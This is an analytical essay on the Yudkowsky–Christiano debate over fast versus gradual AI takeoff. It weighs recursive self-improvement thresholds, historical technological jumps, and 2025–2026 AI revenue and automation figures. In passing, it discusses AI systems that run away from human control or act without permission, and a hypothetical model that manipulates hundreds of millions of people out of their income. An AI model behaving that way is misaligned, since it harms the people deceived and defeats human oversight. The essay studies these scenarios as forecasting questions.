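Yudkowsky thought the leap from chimpanzees to humans showed that the space of possible designs contains places where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability." The commentary that opens the log of his conversation with Christiano sketches how this might happen in AI. Chimpanzees already have perception, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and humans perhaps added reflection. An AI with the equivalent parts could have a hundred times as many chips as soon as somebody paid for them, and could run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast. It would then have more brainpower than its designers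 had put into building it, and could design a better AI.

### Elephants, dinosaurs and brain size

On September 21, Cotra asked what Yudkowsky would conclude if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. He said that would be "a pretty different world," in which adding more of the same brings predictable returns and intelligence is less dangerous by default. Christiano and colleagues then discussed natural history at length.

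Yudkowsky asked why elephants had not become generally intelligent, since their brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. He thought large dinosaurs were an even better example, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their food than of our ancestors' food. If size were enough, dinosaurs should have become generally intelligent first. He concluded that brains had to evolve better algorithms before larger brains became an advantage. Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses and asked whether anyone had calculated how long evolution should have taken, but Yudkowsky had no such calculation.

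Elephants are a weaker example than their brain weight suggests. In 2014, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex had under 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human. Yudkowsky's question still applies in another form, though, because an animal that size could have supported as many cortical neurons as a human has.

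Christiano replied that evolution does not give animals every ability they could support. Birds get more intelligence out of less brain tissue than primates do, so small, clever brains that need few resources are possible, yet most animals lack them. He thought intelligence was not very useful in most ways of life. Brain size in birds and primates had been growing at an accelerating rate long before humans existed. He guessed that if primates had not got there first, "beating out birds by a hair," elephants would have produced a smart descendant within perhaps 100 million years, and dinosaurs within several hundred million.

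Yudkowsky said that brains growing fastest in the cleverest animals was what he would predict if intelligence depended on algorithms. Christiano agreed, provided that chimpanzees and birds already had the good algorithms. Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require the second innovation in the same way. By his own reasoning, 95 percent of what our ancestors had and dinosaurs lacked should already have been in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected, though less firmly, that many genes affecting brain circuitry had spread while human brains were growing.

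Christiano also conceded that he might be lumping brain size together with the changes in brain structure that usually accompany it. He would accept that humans and ancestors with brains a third the size were separated by differences as large as the one between LSTMs and transformers, if there had been about ten such differences earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent differences and 243 earlier ones, and Christiano said he would accept that too, although he then called 27 implausible. Yudkowsky admitted he no longer knew what they disagreed about.

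Christiano's most specific evidence was an extrapolation from the weak correlation between larger brains and higher intelligence scores among humans. Extending it down to a chimpanzee's brain gives a gap of about four standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 40, which Christiano thought was in the right range after allowing for modest adaptations to culture. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones. The extrapolation is a rough check at best, since it goes far beyond the people who were measured and no intelligence scale fits both species. But it gives some reason to doubt that explaining the gap between chimpanzees and humans requires a separate ingredient.

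Yudkowsky said he would value evidence of selection on brain genes unrelated to brain size. Biologists have found human-specific genes that affect the number of neurons and others that affect their connections. ARHGAP11B increases the number of cells that produce neurons in the cortex, while SRGAP2C makes connections between neurons mature more slowly and become denser. Neither discovery shows how much of the difference in intelligence between humans and other apes comes from the number of neurons and how much from their connections.

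In a later discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Tallinn suggested that those who expected gradual progress could place the threshold in culture. On this account, human brains changed only enough to accumulate knowledge over generations, and that knowledge made spaceships possible. That explains why a small change in brains had such a large effect, but an AI that learns from human writing starts with the accumulated knowledge.

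Cotra returned to Yudkowsky's concession as their debate with Christiano continued. If the difference between apes and humans might be a matter of size, she thought, Yudkowsky should be more open to AGI emerging from long, incremental work on present methods. He answered that the first airplane to fly did not need to be made of a new material. This is a good reply, but it means that his case now rests on there being some level of ability at which more of the same ingredients suddenly produces different behavior, rather than on a missing ingredient.

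### Cheetahs and robots

In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to work out what a mind just below the threshold would be good for. Yudkowsky imagined general intelligence as a substance, G, that is useful only in large amounts. A thousand years ago, humans still could not move as fast as cheetahs, so someone investing in speed would have funded better muscles and tendons. Investors might likewise fund ordinary robots until AGI was nearly finished.

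Christiano thought the analogy compared the wrong things. A human outrunning a cheetah corresponds to an AGI working as a better robot, but he cared about when AI would replace the people who design robots. Evolution offers no parallel, because natural selection could not use early humans to improve cheetahs. He argued that AGI would be "mediocre before it is great," and that the mediocre version would be extremely valuable for speeding up research, above all research on AGI itself. He expected this to begin years before the end. To Yudkowsky, a world where AI could replace humans at designing robots sounded like one that was about to end or already had.

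### One Steve Jobs

On September 28, Yudkowsky also pointed to how hard it is to replace exceptional people. He said that Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs had unlimited money to spend on a successor and could not find anyone 90 percent as good at his job. Yudkowsky had himself written a long series of essays on rationality, partly in the hope of producing people who could replace him, and thought he had largely failed. He reasoned that people are far more alike in design, and far more numerous, than AI projects will be. If even the best people have no close equals, he saw no reason to expect the leading AI to have one. He said that anyone who expects gradual AI progress would also have expected Jobs to find a replacement.

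Christiano said he expected progress in each field to resemble past progress in that field, and that AI benchmarks were a better guide to AI than the example of Steve Jobs. Ngo asked for a source on the search for Jobs's successor, and Yudkowsky said he was relying on what an acquaintance had told him. Ngo also said that Apple's share price looked healthy.

The Jobs example compares people alive at the same time, whereas Christiano's claim is about how the best available system changes from year to year. The example also partly supports Christiano, because Jobs and his rivals had the same kind of brain. If their results still differed so much, large differences in impact do not require a new kind of mind.

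### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky made his claim most sharply with an analogy to nuclear physics. When an atom in a reactor splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback does not work like that, because reactions with factors of 0.999 and 1.001 behave completely differently.

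Suppose each reaction starts with 1,000 splits. After 1,000 steps, the one with a factor of 0.999 is down to about 370 splits per step, and the one with a factor of 1.001 is up to about 2,700. After 10,000 steps, the first has died out and the second is producing about 22 million. In AI, a step is an improvement the AI makes to itself. If each improvement leads to slightly less than one more of the same size, progress depends on people continuing to work on it, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the AI can continue without them.

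But a reaction just past the threshold can be very slow. At a factor of 1.001 it takes 693 steps to double, and at 1.1 it takes about 7. The speed depends on how long each step lasts and how far the factor keeps rising. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, reached a factor of about 1.0006. Its power doubled roughly every two minutes, so the team had plenty of time to insert the control rods. Fermi could also measure the factor as his team built the reactor. Nobody knows how to measure such a factor for AI, so crossing the threshold without noticing is a realistic worry.

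Yudkowsky described the AI that ends the world as, among other things, the first to go "over neutron multiplication factor 1," the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Christiano agreed that this was the real disagreement and called such models "bonkers." Two weeks later, he explained that he thought GPT-3, with a little engineering, could already improve itself without limit, just far more slowly than humanity does. He admitted that its computers would break before it learned to repair them. On his view, a machine can be self-sustaining and still be too slow to matter, and the important threshold comes later, when it improves faster than human civilization. He thought the same was true of our ancestors, who could have developed a civilization over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to improve their minds meaningfully. If they had been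 slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken them.

### A year, then six months, then three

Christiano expected AI's output to double about every year while people were improving it. Once AI took over that work, he expected the next doubling to take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The fifth of these faster doublings would take eleven days, and all of them together, continued indefinitely, would take twelve months, so the last few weeks look much like Yudkowsky's picture. Christiano called this the most extreme fast scenario that seemed plausible to him, since it assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers and that earlier AI has had no effect on the physical economy.

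Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to run away in two years would exist before one able to do so in two hours. Christiano guessed that they would come about thirteen years apart. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be much shorter, with the time needed to run away dropping from infinite to short within a narrow range of ability, as it does for the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

He thought the start could be gradual. On November 5 he described adding a gear, after which things might move slowly enough at first that "humans keep on pushing it along," before building up quickly. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50 percent, after which everything goes 50 percent faster.

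### AI research in 2026

People still drive AI progress, but AI is doing a growing share of the work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

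A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months could come from steady improvement, even though it looks like a gear being added. If most research tasks need roughly similar ability, a steadily improving model will become able to do many of them within a short time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a quarter of the work is not the same as producing a quarter of the progress. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.7 times faster.

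Independent tests have been less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, though another company's model had much the same result on one of them. Outside AI research, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's summary in September. Yudkowsky was asking about this kind of bottleneck when he brought up journal editors.

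### Whether the loop sustains itself

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what happens if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. They defined r as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so r = 1 is the threshold, like a multiplication factor of 1 in Yudkowsky's argument. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

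| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | No limit |
| 1 | 6 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| Research never gets harder | 11 days | 12 months |

The last row is Christiano's schedule. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which is generous, because new ideas usually get harder to find. So there can be a threshold, as Yudkowsky said, but an AI can still take years to run away after crossing it.

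Davidson and Eth thought r was more likely than not above 1, but estimates vary a lot between kinds of software, and some are below 1. Chips are also an obstacle, since AI researchers need them for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four laboratories to estimate whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips. They found that researchers substitute well for chips when computing power is counted in the ordinary way, but hardly at all on the assumption that experiments must grow along with the largest models. These results lead to opposite conclusions about a runaway.

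Observers of the industry were also divided in 2026. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry." The same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why no such explosion was visible, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's capability index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024. None of this is evidence against Christiano's schedule, which is also flat until AI takes over.

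The evidence fits less well with Christiano's prediction that world output would double in four years before AI could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering for newer and probably harder questions. If Christiano meant only running experiments that someone else has specified, AI can very likely do much of that already. If he also meant choosing the question and judging the answer, the two rejected results suggest that it cannot. On the first reading, he could still be right if the four years are just beginning, but world output would have to double by about 2030, and it is still growing by about 3 percent a year.

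## Past technologies as a guide to AI

On September 21, when the discussion turned from Go to older inventions, Christiano said that AI would be like early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels or genome sequencing. He said Yudkowsky was claiming that it would be like nuclear weapons. Christiano called nuclear weapons the "outer limit" of what looked plausible, a case in which somebody can spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage over everyone else. He guessed that Yudkowsky saw the gradual view as the one that depended on an odd choice of precedents.

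He guessed right. Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily point to the Wright Flyer, the first powered airplane, as to the atomic bomb.

### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a measure of performance across a large industry, and Christiano agreed. An innovation is something new that a few people find. It may come suddenly and is usually not worth much at first. In an industry, thousands of people make small improvements that add up to a predictable curve. Christiano later roughly defined an innovation as something that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. A $100 million startup that cuts costs tenfold in a field where a hundred startups have spent $10 billion would count.

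Christiano thought that innovations seldom have big effects until they have grown into industries, because making something valuable nearly always takes a lot of work and large rewards attract a lot of people. Yudkowsky accepted that it often takes a lot of work, but said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough and that core research teams often don't grow well past fifty. Christiano's conclusion also requires assuming that several groups will spend $10 billion before anyone spends $100 billion, and that the $10 billion already buys much of the benefit.

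### The Wright Flyer

Cotra explained how the Wright Flyer fits the gradual view. It was a poor prototype, and aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. On this view, progress should be smooth in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of traveling a mile, but in 1903 almost nobody was trying to improve how high people could fly. She said AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, in something like AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers into deep learning.

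Yudkowsky thought the first airplane flight corresponded to AGI itself. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he told Christiano and colleagues on September 23. He didn't think anyone could have predicted the flight by studying which earlier vehicles had made money.

The early history of aviation gives some support to both of them. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 include only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956. But on a graph of the fastest Atlantic crossings, ships held every record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none had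 been able to fly the 1,600 miles, so all of that improvement appeared on the graph at once.

Steady progress can cause a jump when it crosses a threshold, as Yudkowsky says. But the first airplane had little effect for years, and anyone tracking how far airplanes could fly would have seen the jump coming. Grace says the same about intercontinental missiles, since a rocket must be very fast to cross an ocean, and rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds. For AI, nobody knows which measure corresponds to range or where the threshold lies.

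### The atomic bomb

One can rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job as one unit of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from around 0.5 to 2 on this scale. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, an increase that would have taken some seven thousand years at the old rate.

Christiano thought the atomic bomb was a more sudden advance than almost anything else, but less sudden than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He first said the United States was outspending nearly the whole rest of the world on weapons, then corrected the US share to about 35 percent of global munitions spending, with the project taking "only a couple percent" of the total.

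These figures are roughly right. Grace puts the cost at $23 billion in 2018 dollars, or about $2 billion at the time. That was a little over 1 percent of the roughly $180 billion the United States spent on munitions during the war. By postwar estimates, the American share of the main powers' arms production was closer to 40 percent. The work took about six and a half years, from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to the first test in July 1945.

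Christiano mentioned the spending on the atomic bomb to show that only an enormous military power could have built it first, which is probably true. But that spending was only about 1 percent of a very large industry's budget, and it produced an advance that the other 99 percent would not have reached in centuries. This is awkward for Christiano, since Yudkowsky worries that something similar could happen in AI.

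Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether Christiano would like to dismiss the atomic bomb too. He said it arguably did little that large numbers of ordinary bombs could not have done, and that Japan surrendered partly because it believed the United States had many more atomic bombs. He added that there must be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Grace and her colleagues had already examined destruction per dollar and found no clear gain from the first nuclear weapons, though they called the evidence weak. Christiano thought a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars would have made the bomb significantly better value. A graph of cost, however, does not show that one airplane could now do what had taken hundreds.

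The Manhattan Project also produced nuclear reactors, which fit Christiano's pattern much better. Fermi's reactor initially ran at half a watt, and less than two years later engineers started one at Hanford, Washington, designed for 250 million watts. The bomb had no such weak first version, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The first test released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

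Grace lists four things that may explain the jump. Nuclear weapons relied on a newly discovered source of energy and on a threshold, the investment was far larger than any before it in explosives research, and by the time people understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at huge scale. AI differs in the last two respects, since researchers have been trying to build general AI since the 1950s and spending has grown over many years. Yudkowsky would say that AI does have a threshold. His colleagues' later argument focused on whether AI also has anything like a new source of energy.

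### A survey of sudden progress

The most systematic evidence on past jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and her colleagues expanded until April 2020. They looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, chose metrics for each, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came, as Christiano did for Go.

They counted any jump of at least ten years, and called it large if it was at least a hundred. They also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to be a clear departure from it. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and clear.

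| Event | What jumped | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Four taller record pyramids within about a century |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Lost money for years, then laid telegraph cable |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Worked for about a month |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Lasting service |
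| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | Small shells, and too inaccurate for anything but a city |
| Nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Won a newspaper's cash prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | The world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | Not clearly cheaper than ordinary bombs |
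| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | Much faster progress afterwards |

Many of these jumps fit Christiano's description of innovations. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything above about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was built largely because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. Of the 88 jumps in the survey, 73 were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job. This is the survey's best evidence for Christiano's claim that progress is smooth where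 people care about the result, although it rests on only six trends.

The two AI trends had no jump of ten years either. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a trend that was just two years long. On September 24, Christiano found a better example in the original transformer paper, and he called it evidence against his view. He read the paper as showing that transformers needed about a hundred times less computing power than earlier systems for English–German translation, and about ten times less for English–French, but he suspected that the larger number was off. The paper's figures suggest he was right to doubt it. On English–German, the smaller transformer beat the best earlier single model with about a sixth of that model's training computation, and the best combination of several models with about a twentieth of that combination's.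 Even a sixfold saving is a lot for eight people to achieve in a field that Google already cared about. Christiano expected jumps like this to shrink as AI became more crowded.

### How common jumps are

About a third of the trends in the survey contained a large, clear jump. AI Impacts warns that this is an upper bound on how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* used a wider list of technologies to try to estimate how often jumps happen. A commenter on that post explained that the survey included a case only if somebody had suspected a jump and a first look had supported the suspicion.

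In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the problem to a long walk. Someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau and met three cliffs still needs a good reason to believe that the biggest cliff yet is one mile ahead. He thought Yudkowsky had not given one. He also reported that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's four-year doubling a 69 percent chance, down about 4 points since the debate. The median answer in a small reader survey had moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Alexander therefore awarded the win to "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally," judging by whom the audience believed rather than who was right.

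The walking comparison is fair for judging the chance of a cliff in the next mile. But the sudden view is about whether AI will reach one particular height by way of a cliff, and cliffs cover a lot of height. In the AI Impacts data, the average trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, yet such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Shulman had this in mind when he said a given milestone is disproportionately likely to fall in an unusually fast stretch, but still probably won't. He thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for AGI to arrive through an unprecedented leap in algorithms just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development.

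Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can also miss sudden changes. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, a secret project that used ten thousand times as much as anyone else would be less than four years ahead of the trend. The survey would not count this as a jump of any kind, but it would be very sudden for governments and rival companies, and it would leave no room for the four years of rapid growth that Christiano expected.

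### Bensinger's argument

Bensinger could not see why the history of other technologies should matter much for forecasting AI. There may or may not be an undiscovered algorithm that can reason like a human scientist without enormous computing power. He argued that this is a fact about computer science, and he saw no reason why bridges or ships would have developed differently if such an algorithm existed. Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and compared the approach to someone at the dawn of humanity trying to forecast spaceflight from the variation in how high different species fly.

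Cotra replied that the survey assumes no deep similarity between bridges and AI, only that people try hard to improve both. It helps estimate how often somebody finds an idea that is much better than what everyone else is doing. It was not meant to predict the size of AI's eventual effects, which she and Christiano both expected to be enormous.

Bensinger developed his argument in the *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, which Christiano and colleagues held over ten days from September 23. He accepted that history looks more like a well-designed game, where players gain strength one level at a time, than a game full of cheat codes. But he argued that it is not crazy to think machine intelligence might take over the world, because general intelligence has already done so once. It would be crazy to think the same of a coffee startup, since no coffee company has ever done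 it.

He then imagined an alien who tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day allow a bomb that can destroy a city. The sizes of past boats and buildings would be almost no help in estimating how much more than a city the bomb could destroy, and even very uncertain physics would be better. Similarly, he thought one should use what human-level scientific reasoning can accomplish to estimate the effect of the first AI capable of it. He compared relying on past technologies instead to standing in a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books.

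Shah disagreed, arguing that if newly discovered facts have very rarely had an immediate large effect in other fields, there is probably some reason for it, even if nobody knows what it is, and the reason may apply to AI as well. If one technology in twenty had made such a jump, he would start with a probability of about 5 percent that AI would, and adjust it as he learned more. He compared this to guessing whether a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. It is reasonable to guess that she probably doesn't, and to change that guess after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. He agreed that "totally new physics" would be a reason to move a long way from 5 percent, but he saw nothing comparable in AI and did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

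Ngo found Bensinger's main point fairly compelling but thought history had other uses. It may show that great leaps of insight are rare, so that if there is a slow route to AGI, people will probably find that one first. It may also show that people tend to exaggerate how different new technologies are from old ones. Bensinger replied that neither would help anyone in 1800 estimate the power of the bomb. This is a good answer about the bomb's power, but Christiano's claim was also about the order in which people find things, and Ngo's first point is relevant to that.

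Karnofsky's worry was that if he gave a jump a more than 5 percent chance because it depended on unknown facts about computer science, he would have to do the same for each of countless startups whose plans depend on unknown facts about physics or chemistry. Peter Thiel, whose idea of secrets Yudkowsky had relied on, had invested in many such companies, and as far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to its original vision.

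The Manhattan Project provides an example of the kind of reasoning Bensinger wanted. Its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated how much energy nitrogen nuclei could release by fusing and how quickly the hot air would lose it, rather than looking at how often earlier explosives had done something unexpected. They found that the fire could not sustain itself. They could do this only because they had a theory of nuclear reactions and some measurements to put into it. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that allows a similar calculation about AGI, and until somebody does, Shah's procedure of starting from a base rate and adjusting is reasonable.

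Being very confident for or against a jump is much less reasonable. A survey of bridges, ships and telegraphs can justify a low starting probability for one, somewhere between Shah's 5 percent and Grace's 14, but evidence about AI itself should soon outweigh it. Bensinger said he would not be confused by someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario a 25 percent chance and found Yudkowsky's own confidence absurd, but he was confused by dismissing it at 5 percent just because AI research is a fairly efficient market. His argument doesn't support a figure of 90 percent either, since it is only about where an answer would have to come from.

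Yudkowsky expected AGI to be a disaster largely because he expected it to be different from past technologies, and he did not claim that precedents proved him right. He said that if AGI were just like coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, he would not be much more worried about it than about those. Christiano was happy to leave the disagreement there, but he wished it came with some prediction of how AI would look different before the end.

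## Investment, revenue and economic growth before AGI

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to making testable predictions when they discussed money. Christiano expected AI revenue to grow every year, and expected that revenue, along with the prospect of more, to fund further research. Yudkowsky expected AI to become capable of many things that nobody would allow it to do, so he expected the economy to look much the same until an AGI could act without permission.

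### Why Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth

In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky asked what good it does to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it eleven months later. An AI that produced the design instantly would have shortened that time by less than 1 percent.

Yudkowsky thought much of the economy was like this. Arguing with Christiano that night, he said that airplanes and medical technology cost what they do mainly because of regulation, and that building houses is illegal. He compared the situation to e-gold, an online currency backed by gold, whose owners the United States had prosecuted. He said that making e-gold 10 percent better would have achieved nothing, and that somebody had to invent Bitcoin to get around the authorities. He asked where there was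 room for a general AI revolution, short of an AI able to overthrow governments.

When Christiano and colleagues returned to the subject on September 21, Yudkowsky gave the example of a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations. He called it economically almost worthless, although someone could fence off a new city where such cars were the only traffic. He could imagine a world without limits on immigration, housing or medicine, where people had finished such cities years ago and output might well double before AGI, but he said that Earth is not that world.

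Self-driving cars have since done better than he suggested. Waymo carried passengers on about 15 million driverless rides in 2025, on ordinary city streets without fences and with regulators' permission. California suspended the permits of its rival Cruise in 2023, but only after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. This fits what Shulman told Christiano and colleagues later the same day, that regulators had been keen to permit cars as safe as human drivers and that Waymo was still working on safety and cost. But Uber alone arranges more than 10 billion trips a year, so Yudkowsky was right that the economic effect would be small for a long time.

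He was also right about translation. He thought flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI and still leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because language is only one of them. Language models now translate the major languages well, and governments have not loosened their visa rules as a result.

### Industries that AI could enter

Christiano answered by listing things that companies can improve without much interference, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the computers and other equipment in data centers. He granted that some governments would refuse to let people build, but he thought it improbable that all would. Yudkowsky replied that every developed country rejects open borders, and that regulators in these countries almost always make the same mistakes.

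Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and that programmers were starting to use Codex for routine code. Neither use needed a regulator's approval or involved customers directly, and she thought huge gains could come from industries of that kind. Yudkowsky said that Codex mattered far more than the chip scheduling, which would soon reach the limit of its usefulness. He guessed that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, but said he could well be wrong.

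Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He was betting that spending would rise to something more like trillions before AGI. Yudkowsky asked whether that money would come from current profits or the hope of future ones. Christiano said it would come mostly from hope, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions by then too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

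He allowed that investment could still grow quickly if AI made huge profits in a way the authorities failed to stop, as Bitcoin had. His example was a copy of GPT-5 that talks hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income. This exception turned out to be much wider than he imagined, because it covers ordinary software. OpenAI released ChatGPT without asking anyone's permission. Italy's data protection authority blocked it in the spring of 2023, but only for about a month.

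### The Codex forecast

On September 14, 2021, Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. He gave this as an example of the boring outcomes his view predicts, and said that Yudkowsky, who thought almost anything could happen, should be surprised each time one occurred.

The table compares the forecast with individual coding products. To be generous to Christiano, it assumes that Codex was already earning the full $10 million when he spoke, so revenue after t years is $10 million × 2^t.

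| Date | Christiano's curve | Product | Its annual revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $43 million | GitHub Copilot | at least about $100 million | 2 |
| November 2025 | $180 million | Claude Code | $1 billion | 6 |
| February 2026 | $214 million | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | 12 |

The Copilot figure multiplies the million paying users that Microsoft reported by the cheapest price of $100 a year. The other two are Anthropic's own run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Going from $10 million to $2.5 billion in under four and a half years requires revenue to double every six or seven months. The table also leaves out competitors such as Cursor, which announced in November 2025 that it had reached $1 billion too. (Adding the two together would count some money twice, since Cursor paid Anthropic for the use of its models.)

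The gap has probably widened since. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's total run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if only a tenth of that came from coding, coding revenue would be about 22 times the figure on Christiano's curve.

So Christiano's forecast was much too low, and he had said that large jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky had declined to predict Codex's revenue, but he said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like Codex, which was a good choice. Claude Code reached $1 billion only six months after its public release, which looks a lot like a product appearing out of nowhere. But programmers had been paying for weaker assistants for three years by then, as Christiano expected, and Anthropic could sell to an existing market.

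### Whether the AI industry grew slowly

Christiano named slow growth of the AI industry as a sign that Yudkowsky was right. He admitted that Yudkowsky had not predicted slow growth, but said his own view required AI to reach "absurd levels quite fast," while Yudkowsky's was consistent with AI staying small.

AI revenue is no longer small. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic reported a run rate of $14 billion in February 2026. In May, Clubic reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic's revenue and usage had roughly tripled in the first quarter, a rate that would multiply them about 80 times over a year. He had planned for tenfold growth in a year.

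Later figures are less reliable. Axios reported on September 29, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The Business Times had put the figure at just over $40 billion in mid-August, so the two reports imply a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks. One of them may be wrong, or the sources may have counted different things. But even by the company's own statements, revenue was more than tripling in a year.

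### Fifty billion and ten trillion dollars

Yudkowsky had already said he would start to be a little surprised if an AGI project cost more than one of TSMC's chip factories. He then said that once particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an outside observer could fairly begin to think the world looked a little like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, he thought, the result might be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky four times as likely as Christiano to be right would then think Christiano five times as likely as Yudkowsky.

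Christiano imagined Google spending $100 billion to train one model, with the rest of the industry spending far more in total. He estimated that building transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion, including chips, data centers and research.

The industry has reached the first threshold. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 to $60 billion. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost roughly $47 to $57 billion. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a much larger project on which they intended to spend $500 billion over four years.

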